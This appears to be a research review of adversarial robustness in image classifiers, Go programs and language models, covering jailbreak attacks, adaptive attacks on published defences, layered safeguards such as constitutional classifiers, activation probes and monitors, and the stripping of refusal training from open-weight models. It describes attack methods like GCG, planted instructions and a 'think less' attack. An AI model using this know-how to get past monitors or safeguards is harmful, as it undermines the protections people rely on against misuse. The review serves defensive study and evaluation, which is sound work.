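Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a trend that looks far more encouraging. They tested 36 image models and fitted a line to their average attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after a change:

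$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. For a model with a billion parameters, the logarithm is 9 and the formula gives $141.18 - 120.51 \approx 21\%$. The result reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, a size that many language models passed long ago, and is negative for larger models, which is impossible for a success rate.

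A different curve could describe the same trend without this problem. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size multiplies attack success by 0.61. This curve agrees with the straight line at 100 million and at one billion parameters, and the two separate only beyond that:

| Parameters | Straight line | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 34% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 21% | 21% |
| 10 billion | 7% | 13% |
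| 35 billion | 0% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | −20% | 5% |

The largest model in the study had 2.9 billion parameters, so the data provide little evidence about which curve is closer to the truth. Models of the same size also differed a lot. Swinv2, with 198 million parameters, had a measured rate of 16.8%, but the line predicts 30%. DINOv2-G, which had the lowest rate (10.3%), was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many did almost as well, so data quality seems to matter more than quantity.

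For adversarial robustness, a bigger limitation is that the study didn't test optimised attacks, in which an attacker searches for a change that fools a particular model. It used random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted-in objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. The trend is good evidence that larger models cope better with unusual pictures, but it can't show how they would do against someone choosing the worst one.

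### Language models: size, attack and training

In a 2024 talk, Gleave, of FAR.AI, asked whether the first models capable of causing large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, that ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review was positive.

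The attacker could add a few tokens to each text. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacements for these tokens, tests them and keeps the best. Attack success was the share of correctly classified texts that the model got wrong after the attack.

Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On judging which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Gleave presented these results in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, where he called the overall picture "a mess" and the effect of size weak. Zaremba and colleagues cite another study in which models with more pretraining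 compute were, if anything, less robust to jailbreaks.

Attackers got much more predictable returns. For a given model, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the attacker's compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

Here $s$ is the attack success rate, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. For example, if ten times more compute raises success from 10% to 25%, another tenfold increase raises it to 50%. Larger models usually had a lower starting point and a smaller $b$.

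Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, adding 200 newly attacked texts in each round. Five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds took it below 5%. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total.

The researchers calculated how much compute $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has used compute $D$ on adversarial training. The relation was roughly $A \propto D^{k}$, with $k$ below 1 for every model size. If $k$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, and the defender would have to use four times as much to double it. Gleave had said in October 2024 that doubling the defender's compute doubles the attacker's, but in the version of the paper published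 in 2025, it less than doubles.

Gleave also said that defenders have to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers. The size of this disadvantage depends on the number of attacks, because the defender trains once per model, while these attackers had to search again for every text. On the spam task, an attacker who used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute cut this to under 10%, so the defender used about as much compute in total as the attacker used on ten emails. But an attack that works on many inputs without a new search, such as a universal jailbreak, would remove the defender's advantage.

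The most encouraging result for defenders is that larger models shifted the balance in their favour. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources than defending it. Gleave was less hopeful in his talk because larger models are also more valuable targets.

Protection against one kind of attack carried over only partly to others. Models trained against strings at the end of a text also became more robust to strings inserted 90% of the way through, especially if the models were large. No model became reliably robust to strings at the beginning. Gleave suggested that some jailbreaks, such as those that prompt a model to play a character, may work better on more capable models because these models pick up more of the misleading patterns in their training data.

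### More reasoning at run time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can also spend more compute on each reply. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini more robust. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker used that text to try to make the model answer 42, for instance by filling it with example problems that all had that answer. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker had planted instructions in a web page.

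The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, and longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance. Gaining robustness this way therefore requires only extra time and money per answer, without reducing accuracy.

Reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. An attacking program rewrote requests for harmful information to remove the signs of bad intent, so that a helpful reply might no longer break OpenAI's rules. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety rules to the law. More time can help a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't close loopholes.

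Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement is real but modest, and far from the near-zero attack success rates on arithmetic.

Attackers can also make a model cut its reasoning short, which makes other attacks easier. This "think less" attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a monitor could detect it by checking for unusually short reasoning.

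Smaller open models show a similar pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest setting and 75% at the longest. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found a danger in longer reasoning when attackers can read it. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of giving away something harmful or secret, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

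$$1 - (1-p)^L .$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, as one model's reasoning got longer, the share of cases in which it stayed free of the attacker's material fell from about 90% to below 20%. The damage depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final answer, and longer reasoning still helps protect that answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and can do harm before they reach an answer.

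Images are harder to defend with extra run-time compute. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, point out that on 200 attacked photographs, attack success against a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39%, even at the highest level of reasoning. They suggest that a model can't follow an instruction to resist an attack if the attack has already corrupted its internal representation of the picture. They hypothesize that extra compute helps more when the attacked data resemble the model's training data, in which case models that are already fairly robust would benefit most.

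To test this, they used three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had light training and one had heavy training. A white-box attacker tried to make each version misdescribe an object's colour, shape or texture. The researchers added run-time compute crudely, by repeating up to five times a line of text that described the object correctly. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed to succeed, at a very large perturbation budget of 64/255.

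| Adversarial training | No defensive text | Text repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The photographs gave similar results. Step-by-step reasoning raised the heavily trained version's accuracy from 62% to 73% and the ordinary version's from 38% to 44.5%, though the second gain was not statistically significant at the 1% level the researchers used. Size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. On a harder version of the test, with 1,000 possible answers instead of 30, a model with 90 billion parameters scored 27% without reasoning and 27.5% with it.

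The heavily trained version looks better in this test than it would against a determined attacker, because the adversarial photographs were made to fool other models. Adversarial training also reduced its accuracy on clean photographs; with reasoning, it got 72.5% right, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. Still, the results suggest that run-time compute supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

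### Superhuman Go programs

The strongest evidence against the hope that capability brings robustness comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs play far better than any person. They learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training, and an attacker can only make legal moves. If capability were enough for robustness anywhere, it should be enough in Go.

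Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attack required querying the network but not access to its parameters.

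The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

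KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, and it uses more run-time compute when it examines more positions, called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions cut the adversary's win rate by only about 25 percentage points.

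Human amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but people can learn its trick. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Others used the trick to beat several other leading programs. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and apparently nobody had exploited the weakness before.

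In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but further training made it effective again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the attacking and defending programs took turns to improve. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, an older design that processes the board through small local filters. They built it to check whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

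| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
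| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attacks that still worked were variations on the ring. These variations look similar to a person and are about equally easy for a person to stop. The defended programs had learned to handle the particular rings they had encountered, but not rings in general. Because the vision transformer also lost to the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

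The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. The newly trained attacker in the table, which had less than 5% of the defender's training compute, almost always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them. A faster way to generate varied attacks could therefore help defenders a great deal, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

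Go programs are narrow, and the way they learn may make them unusually fragile. FAR.AI's essay leaves open the possibility that systems with both human-level ability and broad general knowledge will be robust. But the Go results show that outperforming people on average, even by a large margin, does not ensure robustness in the worst case.

### How robust people are

Adversarial images can fool people too, though it takes more effort than fooling networks. Bartoldson and colleagues review the main experiments. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images designed to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues generated images using adversarially trained networks. These fooled people more easily, even though researchers often describe changes of that size as barely noticeable. Extra viewing time doesn't always help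 with such images, and it didn't always help with Bartoldson's attacked thumbnails either.

People classify altered images very well when the alterations haven't been optimised to cause errors. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort photographs covered with geometric patterns into ten classes, with no time limit. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the heaviest pattern. With that pattern, the best models in the comparison misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people identified correctly. One of these models was an ordinary network trained on similar patterns, so such training can close much of this particular gap.

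Human vision is evidence that robust recognition is possible, but these experiments don't show how well people would do against attacks designed for them. The thumbnails in Bartoldson's study came from attacks on a network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human accuracy under a direct attack. Likewise, amateurs beat the Go adversary, but it had been trained against KataGo, not against amateurs.

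Nobody can copy a brain or compute its gradients, so anyone attacking human vision has to work with a substitute. Gaziv's results suggest that a robust network is a better substitute than an ordinary one, and a still better substitute might reveal undiscovered weaknesses in human vision.

Outside vision, people have well-known weaknesses. FAR.AI's essay cites cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. An AI system as robust as a person could be less safe in the same job, because an attacker could try attacks on one copy until one worked and then use it on all the others.

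## Jailbreak resistance of language models

No developer has a language model that refuses harmful requests under every attack, so the leading companies put several safeguards around their models to try to make it hard for any one attack to get past them all.

### From request to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with making a chemical weapon. The details differ between companies, but a well-defended system handles the request roughly like this:

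1. An input classifier, a smaller language model trained to recognise harmful requests, reads the prompt and can block it.
2. The main model reads the prompt. Refusal training has taught it to decline such requests, and some developers also train it to reason about their safety rules before it answers.
3. While the model works, monitors check its written reasoning and its internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes on the way to each word.
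4. An output classifier scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off in mid-sentence.
5. Afterwards, slower checks look for patterns of misuse, and the company can ban the account.
6. If a jailbreak gets through and the company learns of it, staff can retrain a classifier to block it for all users at once.

Layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same 10%, the second adds nothing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI raised this problem on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Monitors of internal activity use little compute, but they draw on the same activity as the model's decision to refuse, so their failures may coincide. If he could keep only one layer, Gleave would monitor the conversation and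 make the model reason in writing before it answers. He said that even a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harmful thing it is about to do.

The repair step had a public test in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so in its view the bypass gave attackers no new capability.

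Fixing a jailbreak also depends on someone reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. In the podcast, Gleave described reporting similar jailbreaks to two developers. One treated the problem as top priority, and the other replied that it was not on the company's roadmap.

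### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow or block. The rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but block helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

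A bug-bounty program invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

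That prototype refused a lot of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version for practical use, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, although people often quote them together with the second version's fairly small increases in refusals and compute.

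A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described the successor, which uses a single classifier to evaluate the answer together with the question. The earlier system had used separate classifiers for the question and the answer, and further testing had shown that both could miss an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole.

To save compute, a much simpler check runs first. A linear probe takes the list of internal activity values $h_t$ that the model has already computed for word $t$, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

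$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or word piece), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The training method averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. The probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block.

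Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system, each time with eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The last column gives the compute used by the classifiers alone, relative to the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Classifier compute |
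|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The final version adds less than 1% to the compute for running a model, assuming the older classifiers added about 24%, as in the 2025 paper.

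The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found no such jailbreak for the third system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

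The final version would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Most of the improvement on 0.38% has little to do with the new architecture, because the older design refused only 0.073% when rebuilt for this comparison.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Gleave advises against counting on this effect. Researchers at ETH Zurich measured accuracy losses of up to 92%, but in a more recent Anthropic study, newer frontier models lost almost no accuracy.

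### Three ways to measure progress

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. The report compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in the first system, and over seven hours, or about 40 times as long, in the second. However, the Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

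The 40-fold difference is in the working time of a skilled attacker, and it comes from only one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects. Part of it arises because the first attack was already public, while the second had to be invented. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. That difference within one model is almost as large as the difference between the two systems.

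Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment by companies, not to smarter models. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures robustness by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The researchers broke public jailbreaks down into building blocks and had software recombine them, and their estimates assume the attacker uses the same tools. In July 2026, the estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000.

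The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by an expert, and it gives the last figure as a statistical lower bound. In simplified form, the reasoning is that if 1,000 random attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 330 before one does. The bound grows with the number of attacks tested, and the true figure could be far higher. It could also be lower for a cleverer attacker, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal. FAR.AI calls the result a floor. For some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search.

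The range from $58 to $14,000 compares four models on one date, so it doesn't show a trend. It supports Davies's explanation, since all four were frontier models and the prices differed by a factor of more than 200. Gleave also noted that Gemini and Grok hold up much better on biology than on chemical, radiological or nuclear topics, which suggests that their developers know how to build stronger safeguards but have applied them mainly to biology.

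According to the podcast's notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break the best OpenAI and Anthropic systems. If that means at least two working weeks, it is more than ten times the Institute's seven hours. But this is an informal estimate by a different team, so it is only weak evidence that the trend continued into 2026.

The third measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, an AI security company that organises public attack contests, reports this for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, released in the same week. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In Gray Swan's November contest, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

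A break here means one successful attack on one request, so a model can have a break rate above zero even if nobody knows a universal jailbreak for it. The break rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The technology company Cisco broke GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of cases with a single message and in 24.7% over a whole conversation. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models tested, and some models were broken less often over a conversation than with a single message.

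### From one attempt to a hundred

A break rate of 1.4% seems low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.014$ and $n = 100$, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.986^{100} \approx 0.76$. If a model resists 98.6% of attempts, about three quarters of attackers who tried 100 times would therefore succeed at least once.

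Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 14% of the time and the other nine have nothing that works. The average is still 1.4% per attempt, but after 100 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, and further attempts hardly change that.

Gray Swan's figures suggest that success is very unevenly distributed. In one set of contest results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages with the same chance of success, practically all would have broken a model at least once. Only 1,179 did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so the figures reflect differences in persistence as well as skill.

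An attacker can also use a refusal to learn what to change, so a skilled person's hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first.

Attackers on a monitored service don't have unlimited attempts, either. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance $b$ of getting the account banned. Only a success or a ban ends the series, so the chance that success comes first is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b} .$$

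With $p$ at 1.4% and $b$ at 5%, this is about 22% for one account, far below 76%. But an attacker with ten accounts would have a 92% chance of success, if each account had an independent 22% chance. How much bans help therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. Gleave considers bans weak for now, because account resellers make them easy to get around. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, but he said that everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each ban expensive for the attacker without requiring anyone to prove their identity.

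A single successful jailbreak may not help an attacker much, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs correct, detailed answers to most of them. Sharma and colleagues say they focus on universal jailbreaks for this reason.

### Claimed and adaptive attack success

All these figures depend on which attacks the testers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested how much this matters. The team attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search program not tailored to the defence.

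Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that used feedback from the defended system and plenty of computing power. They followed each defence's original test procedure where possible, so the attack success rates are not comparable between defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | As low as 1% for two of them | Above 95% |
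| Training on known attacks | 3 | 2% for one of them | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | – | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Near zero for one of them | 95% for one, every case for the other |

They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the humans as a group succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, a simple program finds better attacks than any person. Defences for language models are therefore harder to test, since nobody can use 500 skilled people as a standard benchmark.

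The models in the second group resisted little beyond the attacks they were trained on, like image classifiers trained against a weak attack. Full adversarial training is harder to apply to language models because no method of searching for adversarial text works as well as PGD does for images.

The results show that these 12 defences were weak and that the usual way of testing defences is misleading, but not that every system is easy to attack. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also attacked the defences mostly one at a time, whereas a company's production system combines several and can ban users.

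Anthropic's classifiers have faced a more realistic test than most of the 12, because hundreds of people had a financial incentive to adapt their attacks to them. Even so, in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Whether language models are easier or harder to defend

Rando and colleagues point out that language models have no natural limit on the size of an attack, and argue that the problem of adversarial robustness has become harder to define, solve and evaluate. In early 2025 they warned that "yet another decade of work" might produce no meaningful progress.

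They argue that defenders trying to solve the jailbreak problem lack the two tools that worked best for images: an automatic search for the worst case, which adversarial training needs, and a precise statement of what to prevent, which a proof needs. The remaining defenses are ad hoc measures whose strength nobody can calculate.

They point out that using a language model to judge whether answers are harmful can be circular. A defence that filters answers with the same judge would get a perfect score even if it let through harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. Companies also update their systems without notice, so outside researchers may be unable to repeat earlier experiments.

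The dispute over Fable 5 shows that people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said the model's cyberattack safeguards had been broken. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company holds that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance.

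Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's severity can therefore change over time. One that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it means that a model's record can improve even if the model doesn't change.

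Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent most of it convinced that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many messages. Getting such help is harder than fooling an image classifier, which only requires changing one label, because the jailbroken model has to understand what the attacker wants and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

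Repetition can then help the defender. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching the problem in each of 20 passages, the whole answer gets through only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. This again assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be, since an attack that hides one passage from the monitor may hide them all.

Gleave's argument is plausible for requests that are clearly harmful, and the difficulty of attacking the two best systems supports it. It is weaker for dual-use subjects, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Gleave points out that writing malicious software that hides deep inside a computer is not very different from writing an ordinary driver. In biology, harmful requests are easier to separate from harmless ones, and developers can add a safety margin by also blocking requests that are probably harmless.

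Such safety margins add to the robustness tax. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with safeguards that diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model. This happened when Gleave asked how sake is fermented. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, but the model still didn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier, less capable model is therefore a poor guide to the tax on the most capable ones. Fable 5's good result on the leaderboard may also come partly from refusing so many requests.

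Another position is that full robustness is unnecessary, because a company can combine imperfect safeguards with bans, monitoring and rapid repair until successful attacks are rare and limited in effect. Anthropic takes this approach with Fable 5. The company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and aims to make serious ones difficult and to find them before criminals do. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't find out how secure complicated and secret systems are. They also distinguish the average case, which improves when fewer attacks succeed, from the worst case, in which a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

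Measurement has turned out better than Rando and colleagues feared. Outside organisations have published attack times, costs and break rates for leading systems, and attack times have risen sharply. Their warning about the worst case has held up, because no system is known to withstand skilled testers who have enough time. Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", since attackers have developed better methods every time defenders have made progress.

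Judged by how much an attack costs, this is real progress in a few subjects at a few companies. But attackers can choose a weaker target, and in July 2026 two of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested could be jailbroken for under $300.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Some companies instead release a model's weights, the learned parameters, for anyone to download. Users of these open-weight models can leave out the classifiers and monitors, and can cheaply remove the refusal training with basic techniques. The developer cannot ban anyone or fix copies people already have.

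*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every high-risk domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. FAR.AI tests every frontier open-weight release and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

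Good safeguards on closed models therefore mainly delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Unless that gap widens, a dangerous ability that a company guards well today may be available without any safeguards within a year. The Institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer, in which governments and companies can prepare, for example by fixing software flaws. Its value depends on how fast they act, and Gleave notes that some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates.

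Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would give more lasting protection, because the model would never learn it. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the Institute sees early evidence that it can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Gleave says few developers do it because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. He estimates that a realistic experiment would cost between $100,000 and $2 million, depending on the model's size.

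Filtering still has to withstand an attacker who can retrain the model. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can prevent changes to weights on someone else's computer. The defender can only hope to make the missing knowledge hard to restore. That may work for skills that take a lot of data and expertise to teach, but a group that has both may not need the model's help.

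## Prompt injection against AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending messages, running code or paying bills. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to use those tools by writing a web page, email or document for someone's agent to read. The person using the agent is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

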